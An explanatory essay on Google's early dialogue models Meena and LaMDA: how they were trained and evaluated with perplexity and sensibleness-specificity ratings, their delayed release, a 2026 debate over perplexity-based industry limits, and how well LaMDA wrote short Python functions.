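# Meena and LaMDA: what the first large dialogue models could do, and what it was taken to show about general intelligence

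## The two models and the claim made about them

Meena and LaMDA were chatbots that researchers at Google built before ChatGPT. Google described Meena publicly in January 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Each ran on a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, and could hold an open-ended conversation in English. Hardly anyone outside the company could try either before the second half of 2022.

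Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president and a co-author of the LaMDA paper, used Meena and LaMDA early. In a 2026 interview with the Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, he recalled that the two were "really dumb" next to any current model. "But they could already do those things, in a minimal form." He meant tasks he had once thought far beyond machine learning, such as writing poetry, retelling a story so that its characters hold different philosophical ideas, or writing code from a plain-language description. He said the models could write a short, working function (a self-contained piece of program code) that did not appear in their training data. They could also offer an analysis of a few lines of verse, and make a joke and then explain the humour in it. They could apply a new term that a user had defined in mid-conversation, which is an instance of what researchers call in-context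 learning. He concluded that the rest was "a matter of more scale and a matter of tweaking", with no profound qualitative jump left before what he would call general intelligence.

He was recalling events from some five years earlier, and he gave no prompts, transcripts or count of failed attempts. He credits the abilities to both Meena and LaMDA, but names only LaMDA when he explains what changed his mind. His book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), which the think tank Antikythera has put online, likewise dates the change to 2021, when he stayed up late many nights chatting with LaMDA. The distinction matters because the two models differed about fiftyfold in size and, more importantly, learned from very different text.

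### From next-word prediction to a reply

Agüera y Arcas worked on a simpler kind of language model before LaMDA. In 2015 his team at Google began work on the word suggestions for Gboard, the company's phone keyboard. Such a system guesses the next word in a sequence. If the program adds each guess to the sequence and runs the model again, it can produce a sentence or a whole paragraph. Some guesses are easy, and a program that only counts which words follow which will complete "Humpty". But to finish "When the cat knocked over my water glass, the keyboard got", a model needs something equivalent to knowing what water does. Another of his examples requires the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies. Everybody in the field knew that perfect prediction would require general intelligence, but he writes that nobody expected simply training an excellent predictor to produce it.

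Such a model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meena had a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and LaMDA one of 32,000. At each step the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, based on the text so far and on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that came next in human-written text. The first and largest stage of training, on a huge body of text, is pre-training. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples that the developers have chosen or labelled for a purpose.

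After training, the parameters stay fixed, so a user can steer the model only through the prompt, the text that comes before the reply. In one of Google's demonstrations, the developers opened the conversation with a single greeting in which LaMDA introduced itself as Mount Everest. That was enough for the model to answer questions as the mountain, though it occasionally lapsed into the third person.

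There remains the step from scores to actual words. A program could always take the top-scoring token, but dialogue systems usually draw one at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If z_i is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are in contention, with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first comes up 73% of the time. At T = 0.5 that rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 62%. A high temperature therefore brings out rarer tokens, such as the name of a particular film, along with more mistakes. A low one favours safe, common words.

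A single good reply from such a system is limited evidence for the claim, because it is one sample from many possible replies, and the same prompt may produce a joke that isn't funny the next time.

### Meena

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) investigated whether a single neural network could converse well about anything simply by being made bigger, or whether it also needed hand-built components. Their network, Meena, had 2.6 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion for the largest version of GPT-2, the best-known language model of the previous year. Meena was an Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer found by an automated search that used mutation and selection. Google researchers introduced the Transformer architecture in 2017, and nearly all later language models use it. In Meena, one encoder block processed the conversation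 so far, and 13 decoder blocks produced the reply. The decoder was larger because the team's experiments showed that a more powerful decoder was the key to better conversation, as Adiwardana and Luong (2020) explain in the public announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*.

All of Meena's training text came from public social-media conversations. The researchers treated each thread as a tree, with the first message as the root and replies as branches, and followed every path down it. Each message on a path became a reply for the model to predict, with up to seven preceding messages as context. Before creating these pairs, they removed any message that had fewer than 2 or more than 128 tokens, had letters for less than 70% of its characters, contained a web address, came from a user with "bot" in their username, appeared more than 100 times, largely repeated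 the message it answered, or was flagged by a commercial classifier as potentially unsafe or offensive. They also removed every reply beneath a removed message. This left 867 million pairs of context and reply, or 40 billion words.

Those choices bear on what Agüera y Arcas remembers. Program code is full of brackets, digits and operators, so the 70% rule would have removed a good deal of whatever code people had posted, and the length limit would have removed most long listings. If Meena could write a working function, it had rather little code to learn from. The encoder and the decoder also took at most 128 tokens each, or some 85 words at Meena's ratio of about one and a half tokens to a word, so a sonnet would have been too long for it to analyse.

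Meena trained for 30 days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU processors and went through the full dataset 164 times. Adiwardana and colleagues noticed that the model had enough capacity to overfit, meaning it could keep improving on its training text while getting worse on text it had not seen. They therefore added dropout, a standard countermeasure that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Repetition on that scale gives a network ample opportunity to memorise text, so a Meena reply that seemed new may have been memorised.

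Meena used a method its developers call sample-and-rank to choose its replies. It drew 20 complete candidate replies independently at a temperature of 0.88 and returned the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. The researchers compared this with beam search, a common method that searches directly for the most probable sentence. For the question "Why do you like the ocean?", beam search produced seven near-copies of a line about not liking the ocean but loving it, and three replies that asked the user why they didn't like it. Sampling produced varied answers, including one from a marine biology student who had moved to Hawaii a year earlier. The student was fictional. The model had learned from people talking about themselves, and it produced similar text.

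The version of Meena that Google presented as the full one added several components to the network. It sampled each token from the 40 most likely, at a temperature of 1. Because about a third of test conversations had ended in loops, a hand-written rule discarded candidate replies that repeated earlier turns. A separate classifier removed potentially sensitive or toxic candidates. These additions raised Meena's score on SSA, the developers' measure of how often a reply makes sense and fits its context.

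### LaMDA

LaMDA followed Meena, but it was a new network with a new training set. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes models of 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters, and the name usually refers to the largest. LaMDA was a decoder-only Transformer, without Meena's separate encoder, so one stack of 64 layers handled the conversation and the reply as a single run of text.

LaMDA's pre-training data came to 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times Meena's. Half was dialogue from public forums. C4 (a cleaned-up collection of web pages), English Wikipedia, and programming-related sites, such as tutorials and question-and-answer pages, each supplied 12.5%. The remaining 12.5% was split equally between English and non-English web documents.

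If the percentages refer to words, the programming share of LaMDA's training data amounts to about 195 billion words, nearly five times everything Meena was trained on. Thoppilan and colleagues write that they chose the mixture to make the model robust at dialogue while keeping its ability to do other things, such as generate code. The first public announcement, Google's *LaMDA* (2021), did not mention code. It said that LaMDA differed from most other language models because it "was trained on dialogue", so readers could easily have been astonished to see the chatbot write functions. This ability is much less surprising given the list of training data, though we can't tell from the list whether any given function was already in the data.

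Google pre-trained the largest LaMDA model for 57.7 days on 1,024 TPU chips. Each chip has two cores, so LaMDA used the same amount of hardware as Meena for about twice as long. In 3 million steps of 256,000 tokens each, it processed about 0.77 trillion tokens. That is equivalent to a little over a quarter of one pass through its dataset of 2.81 trillion tokens, whereas Meena went over the same conversations 164 times.

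This stage produced a general language model, which the paper labels PT, for "pre-trained". It chose replies much as Meena did, by sampling 16 candidates, with each token drawn from the 40 most likely, and keeping the candidate that scored best on probability and length. Fine-tuning PT then produced the chatbot properly called LaMDA.

To fine-tune LaMDA, paid crowdworkers held thousands of conversations with it, and other workers labelled whether each reply was sensible, specific, interesting and safe. The developers trained the network to predict these labels as well as to write replies, so that the same model could generate candidate replies and grade them. In use, the system discarded candidates with a poor predicted safety score and ranked the rest by adding up the predicted probabilities that a reply was sensible, specific and interesting, with sensibleness counting three times. The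 developers also used the model's predicted labels to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the pre-training dialogue, and trained the model further on those.

Agüera y Arcas (2022) gave a lay account of this stage, in which LaMDA is "instructed" with a few thousand labelled turns of dialogue. That number is on the low side, since the quality labels alone covered 6,400 whole conversations. He illustrates the stage with a question about one's favourite island in the world, with a good answer that chooses Hawaii and a bad one about "the north island". Both answers appear in the 2020 Meena paper, where Meena gave the first and DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, gave the second. The slip is harmless in an essay for general readers, but the same blending of the two systems appears in the interview.

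The last addition was a set of tools: a search system, a calculator and a translator. The model first drafted an answer. In a further fine-tuned step, it sent queries to the tools, received the results as text, and either sent more queries or rewrote the draft. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a conversation about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The draft included the claim that she had influenced the painter Joan Miró, which is close to impossible, since Miró's career was largely over before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, the model dropped the claim and replied instead that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before taking up sculpture, with a link to the source. The search system complicates any discussion of what was in the training data, because the chatbot could answer from a page it had never processed in training.

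The name LaMDA covers both a pre-trained language model and the chatbot tuned from it, and the published evidence is split between them. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in *LaMDA*, a post on Google's research blog, note that researchers across the company made wide use of the pre-trained model, including for program synthesis (the automatic writing of code) and for tasks where the model gets instructions but no examples. Those results may not hold for the chatbot, which had a search tool and was strongly tuned towards pleasant conversation. The Mount Everest test compared the two versions, giving both the same one-line greeting. The pre-trained model stayed in character in 85% of its replies and the chatbot in 91%, but crowdworkers judged only 18% of the pre-trained model's replies helpful, against 65% of the chatbot's. The model could therefore already take up a role from a prompt after pre-training,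 but most of its helpfulness came with the tuning. Agüera y Arcas presumably had his late-night conversations with some version of the chatbot, but he does not say which.

### Who could use them, and when

Much of the release history comes from *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report of March 2023 republished by Fox Business. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer then working on YouTube, started Meena as a side project around 2018. When Google announced it in January 2020, Adiwardana and Luong wrote that the company would not yet release an external research demo because of open problems with safety and bias, but might share the model with researchers in the coming months. The team wanted at least a limited release. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, Google's leadership refused, saying the chatbot did not meet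 the company's principles on safety and fairness.

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, joined the effort, and the team renamed the model LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, as they gave it more data and computing power. From 2020 he and De Freitas also looked for ways to build it into Google Assistant. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives did not release a public demo. At its developer conference in May 2021, Google instead showed two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year to found Character Technologies, a chatbot company.

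LaMDA's technical paper appeared in January 2022. In May, Google announced LaMDA 2 and AI Test Kitchen, an app that let people try the model in a few set activities. Google opened the app to sign-ups in the United States in August. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who became famous in June for claiming that LaMDA was sentient, said Google had considered a fuller release at its May conference but dropped the plan once his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. Google called his claims unfounded and dismissed him in July.

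These refusals are why the record for 2020 and 2021 is so thin. Outsiders could not test the models with their own functions, poems or jokes while Agüera y Arcas was forming his view of them, and the surviving evidence is mostly what Google's staff measured, selected or remember. Google became less cautious soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a public chatbot that ran on LaMDA, and in March it began giving the public access. By then Google already had a larger language model, PaLM, from 2022. It moved Bard to PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, in May 2023 and later to the Gemini family of models, and renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024.

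## How near Meena and LaMDA came to human conversation

Meena's developers also estimated how far the chatbot fell short of a person in conversation. They used perplexity, which a program computes from the model's predictions, and SSA, which comes from people's judgments of its replies. The two were so closely correlated that the developers thought Meena might reach the human level just by getting better at predicting text. This is the nearest thing in Google's published work on Meena and LaMDA to a measured form of Agüera y Arcas's claim that only scale and tweaking remained.

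### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Take a reply of N tokens that a person wrote, and let p_i be the probability that the model assigned to the i-th token, given everything before it. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i ln p_i )

Suppose the reply has four tokens and the model assigned them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, the same as if the model had chosen at random among four equally likely tokens each time. Meena scored 10.2. A model that always put all its probability on the right token would score 1, the lowest possible value, and one that gave every token in Meena's vocabulary equal probability would score about 8,000.

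Training lowers perplexity directly, and a program can calculate it with little computing power. But perplexity only measures how well a model predicts other people's replies. Adiwardana and colleagues needed human judges to find out whether Meena's own replies were good.

### Sensible and specific replies

Crowdworkers answered up to two questions about each reply. The first was whether it made sense in context, and a reply failed if anything in it was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If the reply made sense, they then judged whether it was also specific to the context. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible response to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other conversations. An enthusiastic remark about Roger Federer would be both sensible and specific. Replies that didn't make sense were automatically counted as not specific.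 The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

The developers built GenericBot to show why they needed the second question, whether a reply is specific. GenericBot answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". The judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT. None of GenericBot's replies was specific, so its SSA is (70 + 0) / 2 = 35%. DialoGPT's replies were specific 39% of the time, so its SSA is 51%. The average correctly ranks DialoGPT higher, although GenericBot still scores 35% despite ignoring almost everything the user types.

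Five workers judged each reply, and they often disagreed. Agreement was 76% on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when judges agree perfectly, was only 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Most of this noise averages out over hundreds of replies. When the developers evaluated the same model seven times, its SSA varied by only a point or two. They also asked workers directly whether replies looked human-like. Across the chatbots and the human replies, a linear fit to SSA explained 96% of the variation in those answers (R² = 0.96).

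### How the chatbots scored

The study had a static part and an interactive part. In the static part, each system replied to 1,477 fixed contexts of one to three turns. The developers collected 315 opening lines, some from transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a contest for human-like chatbots, and extended them into longer exchanges. Some of these exchanges test consistency. In one, the chatbot takes over from a speaker who has just said they like science fiction films, so it fails if it replies that it doesn't like films.

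In the interactive part, people chatted with each system about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns. The developers collected 100 conversations for each version of Meena and at least as many for its rivals. The participants knew from the start that they were talking to a machine, unlike judges in a Turing test, who have to work out whether they are.

| System | SSA in free conversation | Conditions that affect the comparison |
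| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 86% | Company volunteers who knew they were talking to another person |
| Meena (full) | 79% | With adjusted sampling, a rule against repetition and a safety filter |
| Meena (base) | 72% | The network alone, choosing the best of 20 candidate replies |
| Mitsuku | 56% | Free website version, not the one that won the Loebner Prize five times |
| Cleverbot | 56% | Only 44% on the fixed contexts |
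| DialoGPT | 48% | Google wrote its own code for choosing replies, as Microsoft's was not available |
| XiaoIce | 31% | Tested in Mandarin, mostly through one shared account |

Meena's lead of 23 points over Mitsuku and Cleverbot is too large for these conditions to explain. Both rivals relied on components built by hand over many years. The comparison with XiaoIce is much weaker. XiaoIce's makers told Google that the shared account and the inability to reset the chatbot between conversations would have hurt its performance, and that a limited version had been running at the time. They had also designed it to keep users coming back over the long term, which SSA doesn't measure. XiaoIce scored 31%, below GenericBot's 35% on the fixed contexts, which is hard to accept as a fair ranking for a chatbot that the volunteers credited with empathy and personality.

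Cleverbot scored 12 points higher in free conversation than on the fixed contexts. Adiwardana and colleagues suspected that it steered people towards familiar topics and scored easy points on greetings and goodbyes, which fill a good part of a 14-turn chat. Meena would have gained some of those easy points too.

People made sense 97% of the time but were specific only 75% of the time, because they sometimes had little to add. Their average of 86% is therefore well below the maximum, and a chatbot could beat it simply by giving fewer generic replies such as "that's nice". The volunteers also had easier conversations than the chatbots, since people tend to say odd things to a machine to test its limits.

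### From perplexity to human level

The developers trained many versions of Meena, varying the number of layers, the length of training and other settings, and plotted each version's SSA against its perplexity. A straight line accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA in free conversation and 94% on the fixed contexts. They concluded that a human-level SSA of 86% was "potentially within reach" if they could lower perplexity further.

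The correlation between Meena's perplexity and human ratings of its replies is good evidence that prediction and conversation improve together. Training rewarded only lower perplexity, yet the model's replies also became more sensible and specific. The correlation surprised the developers because earlier research had found that automatic scores matched human judgements of dialogue poorly.

But the line is useful as a forecast only if it holds beyond the best model they had, and Adiwardana and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether it would. A high R² shows only how well the line fits the versions already trained. Those versions all learned from the same conversations, and a curve that later flattens can look straight over a short stretch. Perplexity also can't fall to 1 on real conversation, because different people answer the same remark differently, and nobody knows how far above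 1 the minimum is.

Reaching 86% would also have meant less than it seems to, because the fixed contexts were mostly small talk about hobbies, opinions, feelings, and likes and dislikes, with some basic knowledge and common sense. They included no factual questions such as how fast a cheetah is, no arithmetic, not even 1 + 1, and none of the common-sense puzzles that researchers design to defeat machines. Users could ask such things in free conversation but did not have to, and 28 turns may be too few to explore a subject in depth or test long-term memory. The developers suggested that later measures might cover humour, empathy, reasoning and question answering.

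A chatbot could therefore match people on SSA and fail at primary-school arithmetic. LaMDA came close to doing so. Thoppilan and colleagues published a transcript in which a user asked how many apples were left after giving away 18,371 of 184,624. LaMDA answered 6 and linked to a web page, although it had a calculator among its tools.

The last seven points of Meena's score came from changes to how its replies were chosen, not from better prediction. Base Meena scored 72%. Limiting each draw to the 40 most likely tokens raised the score to 74%, and the hand-written rule against repetition raised it to 79%. In one of the loops the rule was meant to stop, Meena answered that it would love to go to Japan too, and it kept giving nearly the same answer when the user asked whether it was lying and then complained of being shut out. A better predictor might have avoided such loops without the rule.

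These changes closed half of the 14-point gap between base Meena and people without altering the network or its perplexity of 10.2. An earlier choice, to pick the best of 20 candidate replies instead of generating only one, had added even more, about 10 points. Generating 400 candidates, however, made the replies less sensible than generating 20. These results fit Agüera y Arcas's mention of "tweaking" better than they fit a forecast based on perplexity alone.

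### Size against tuning in LaMDA

LaMDA's developers separated the effects of model size and fine-tuning more clearly by measuring all three sizes of the model before and after fine-tuning. They used Meena's 1,477 contexts to measure sensibleness and specificity. They also asked whether replies were interesting, meaning likely to catch someone's attention, or witty, unexpected or insightful.

Two further measures, safety and groundedness, each had a separate test. Safety is the share of replies that broke none of the developers' rules against harmful or biased output, measured over 1,458 turns that included deliberate provocation. Groundedness covers only replies that make claims about the world, and is the share of those replies whose claims are supported by a known source. All figures are percentages.

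| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion, untuned | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| 8 billion, untuned | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 47.1 |
| 137 billion, untuned | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| 2 billion, tuned | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 |
| 8 billion, tuned | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 |
| 137 billion, tuned | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

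Without tuning, the 137-billion-parameter model made sense only 3.6 percentage points more often than the 2-billion-parameter one, though it was nearly 70 times larger. Even that small gain may not be due to size alone, because the larger model also trained for about six times as many steps. Tuning the larger model added 12.1 points. The tuned 2-billion model beat the untuned 137-billion one on every measure in the table except groundedness. The human-labelled examples used for tuning amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data.

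Thoppilan and colleagues estimated that an untuned model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger than LaMDA to match its 92.3% on sensibleness. By a rough calculation, it would have to be more than a million times larger if sensibleness kept rising with the logarithm of size at the average rate in the table. Three models are far too few to support such a long extrapolation, but they suggest that increasing size without tuning is an unattractive way to reach that score.

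Model size mattered too. Among the tuned models, sensibleness rose by 10.5 points from the smallest to the largest, about three times the gain among the untuned ones, so tuning helped large models more than small ones. Size also helped with facts. Even without tuning, groundedness rose by 12.9 points from the smallest model to the largest, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more uncommon knowledge. Safety barely changed with size, which makes sense because pre-training rewards a model for predicting whatever people wrote, offensive or not. Even with a search tool, the best LaMDA model produced factual replies that lacked support from a known source more than a quarter of the time.

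These results can be loosely compared with Meena's because the contexts were the same. Averaging the table's first two columns gives the largest LaMDA model an SSA of 65.0% before tuning and 85.7% after it. In the Meena study, people scored 82% and base Meena about 72%. The untuned LaMDA model therefore scored lower than Meena despite having about fifty times as many parameters, possibly because only half of its training text was dialogue. The tuned model scored higher than people had. Different workers with different instructions judged the two chatbots, so a gap of a few points means little.

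The larger reservation is that LaMDA's developers had tuned it to score well on the same kinds of label they then used to grade it. LaMDA reached roughly the human score, but by a different method from the one the Meena team had outlined. The two models have different vocabularies, so their perplexities can't be compared, and LaMDA's result doesn't show whether the Meena team's line relating perplexity to score would have held.

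LaMDA's developers also collected replies from crowdworkers as a human baseline, and LaMDA's replies scored higher on interestingness. The developers warned that this baseline may have been weak, because the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write well.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits on AI

In November 2026 perplexity became the subject of a dispute about AI safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use the measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. His argument is a much broader version of the Meena finding. He holds that most of modern AI's intelligence comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly harness that intelligence.

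He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he did not name a first limit. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

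OpenAI published its own figures with the proposal. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to under 0.8 for its newest models. These are logarithms of perplexity, since perplexity cannot be lower than 1. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, OpenAI measured them on its internal source code, so they aren't comparable with Meena's 10.2, which was measured on social-media conversation.

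Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because they cut text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out on the forum LessWrong in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, uses more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. In the earlier example, the model gave the whole four-token reply a probability of 1/256, for a perplexity of 4. If another model gives the same reply the same probability but divides it into eight tokens, its perplexity is the eighth root of 256, which is 2, so it looks twice as good even though it predicts the text no better.

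Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's curve of pre-training loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he wrote that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

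Kaplan's figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also objected that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of unintended behaviour.

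LaMDA's table had already shown the first of these problems on a small scale. The untuned and tuned 137-billion-parameter models shared a pre-training run, and therefore a pre-training loss, but the untuned model made sense 80.2% of the time and the tuned one 92.3%. OpenAI's models later repeated the pattern over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's perplexity figure hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after the pre-training stage. The figure has since dropped sharply again, so the predictor still matters.

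Davidmanheim quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the logarithm reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. The Meena line also left specific abilities unpredicted. It related perplexity to how sensible and specific a reply was, but not to when a model would start to write working code or explain a joke.

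## Writing a short function

The correlation between Meena's perplexity and the quality of its conversation did not indicate when a model would first write a working program. Evidence of that ability has to come from code the models produced.

A function takes an input and returns an output. Writing one here means turning a request in ordinary language into code that runs and gives the right results. Programmers check this with tests, which pair an input with the output it should produce. In Python, the line `assert reverse("abc") == "cba"` does nothing if the function returns the right output and halts the program if it doesn't. With tests, nobody has to judge whether the reply sounds sensible, as the crowdworkers did with Meena. Tests are also more reliable than judging code by its appearance, because two correct programs may hardly share a line and one wrong digit can ruin a program that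 seems fine. The functions discussed here are mostly about five lines long, much shorter than the whole programs that coding agents handle in 2026.

### Three attempts at reversing a string

Thoppilan and colleagues published a short conversation in which a user asked LaMDA for Python code to reverse a string (a sequence of characters). The user then asked how to do it without using extra memory, and then how to do it in another language, C++.

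LaMDA's first function correctly reverses a string. It starts with an empty string and adds the input's characters one at a time, from last to first. Given "abcd", it builds "d", "dc", "dcb" and "dcba", and returns the last of these. The only fault is the missing line breaks and indentation. Python needs these to determine which lines belong to a loop, so a user would have had to restore them before running the code.

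For the second request, the function has to reverse the characters in place. The usual method swaps the first character with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on until the middle. LaMDA's answer has the outline of this method, with a loop and a temporary variable that holds one character during each swap. But a Python program can't change a string after creating it, so the function stops with an error at the first swap.

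The function would fail even on a list of characters, which Python does allow a program to alter. Python counts positions from 0, so in the list a, b, c, d, a is at position 0 and d is at position 3. LaMDA's loop runs i from 1 up to the length minus 2, swapping the items at positions i and (length − i) each time. When i is 1, it swaps positions 1 and 3, which gives a, d, c, b. When i is 2, it swaps position 2 with itself, so the result is "adcb" instead of "dcba".

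The loop should have started at 0, and the partner of position i should have been (length − 1 − i). On longer lists, the loop also runs past the middle and undoes earlier swaps, turning a, b, c, d, e into a, e, c, d, b. For any list of three or more items, the function only swaps the second item with the last.

The C++ answer is a program that asks for a string and prints the result of a function named Reverse. The program declares Reverse at the top but never defines it, so it can't be built. This was arguably the easiest of the three requests, because C++ strings can be modified and one of the standard library files that the answer loads already contains a function that can reverse them.

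LaMDA therefore got one of three requests right, in a conversation that its developers had selected for publication. In their caption, they note the missing C++ function, the unalterable strings and the formatting, but not the faulty positions. In another published conversation, LaMDA wrote a correct "hello world" program in JavaScript, a single line that prints a greeting and is traditionally a beginner's first exercise.

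The transcript supports the claim that LaMDA could write a short function that worked, but it is weak evidence that the function was new. String reversal is a stock exercise in tutorials and job interviews, and LaMDA's pre-training data included tutorials and question-and-answer pages about programming. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) uses "reverse a string" as its example of a task so simple that some form of it would surely be in the training data. Reversing a string in place is nearly as familiar, so the second failure can't be explained by the request being unusual.

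### A larger test of the same network

Austin and colleagues at Google published their study in August 2021, the same year as Agüera y Arcas's conversations with LaMDA. They tested how well language models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters could write short Python programs.

The study does not name its models, but the largest matches the pre-trained LaMDA in every detail that both papers give: 137 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a training set of 2.97 billion documents and 2.81 trillion tokens. Maarten Bosma and Quoc Le co-wrote both papers. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper about its own language models, also lists a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA with nearly the same score on the same problems. The study is therefore the best available measurement of what LaMDA's network could do with code, although it tested the network before the tuning that turned it into a chatbot.

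Austin and colleagues also correct the impression of how much code LaMDA learned from. They counted 13.8 million web pages that mixed code and text, with 18.7 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the dataset. The dataset did not specifically include source code files. Thoppilan and colleagues put the share of programming sites at 12.5%. Both figures can be right if 12.5% is the share of the text the model processed in training, because Austin and colleagues say that training somewhat oversampled pages with code. In that case the estimate of 195 billion words, which assumed that the percentages described the dataset itself, is much too high. The programming pages would then have held less than a third as many tokens as Meena's chat data, which had 61 billion.

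For the test, Austin and colleagues asked crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python to write small problems, each with a description, a function that solved it and three tests. The resulting set, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), had 974 problems for entry-level programmers. Half of the workers' solutions were five lines or shorter, and the longest had 50 lines. In a sample of 100 problems, 58 were mathematical and 43 involved processing lists, with some overlap. The researchers kept 500 problems for testing and 374 for fine-tuning.

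In the main experiment, the prompt contained three solved problems, followed by the description of a new problem and its three tests, and the model continued the text. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, a form of in-context learning.

One problem was to write a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. In the tests, 73 has this property and 70 and 23 do not. The largest model's answer uses a single comparison, `n == 2*int(str(n)[::-1])-1`. The code turns the number into a string of digits, reverses the string, turns it back into a number, doubles it and subtracts 1. For 73, the reverse is 37, and twice 37 minus 1 is 73, so the function correctly returns True. The code gets 63 for 23 and 13 for 70 (Python reads "07" as 7), so it correctly returns False for both.

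This is better evidence for Agüera y Arcas's claim than LaMDA's string reversal. This answer also reverses a string, but the model combined the reversal with arithmetic to test for a property that few people would ever need to check. The worker may have found the problem on a website, since the rules allowed internet references, but Austin and colleagues found little overlap between the workers' solutions and the training data.

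### One try and eighty tries

The largest model solved 59.6% of the test problems, but Austin and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any one of 80 answers passed all three tests. About 17% of the individual answers were correct. The LLaMA paper gives LaMDA almost the same scores, 62.4% with 80 tries and 14.8% with one.

If a single answer to a problem is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent tries is

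1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1/80 and k = 80, that comes to 63%, so a problem that the model gets right only once in 80 answers on average will usually count as solved. Many of the solved problems had only one or two correct answers. If every problem had been equally easy, with p at 17%, the model would have solved nearly all of them in 80 tries. It never solved 40% of them, so its correct answers must have been concentrated on the easier problems.

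Eighty tries are reasonable for a programmer who has tests, because a computer can run all the answers and discard the ones that fail. Someone chatting with LaMDA got one reply, which the system chose from several candidates by predicted safety and conversational quality, without running any code. The one-try score is therefore closer to what Agüera y Arcas would have seen, if his requests were about as hard as these problems and the later tuning made no great difference. After a dozen requests he might have had two working functions, and people remember successes more than failures.

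Model size made a large difference. Austin and colleagues edited some of the problems to remove ambiguities and errors, then compared three models on 100 problems before and after the edits.

| Model size | Solved in 80 tries, original | Solved in 80 tries, edited | Single answers correct, original | Single answers correct, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 35% | 45% | 4.5% | 7.4% |
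| 68 billion | 48% | 61% | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| 137 billion | 63% | 79% | 20.8% | 31.9% |

Some of the failures were therefore due to flaws in the problems. One problem was to find the number of squares in a rectangle, with no explanation of what that meant. On the edited problems, nearly a third of the largest model's individual answers were correct.

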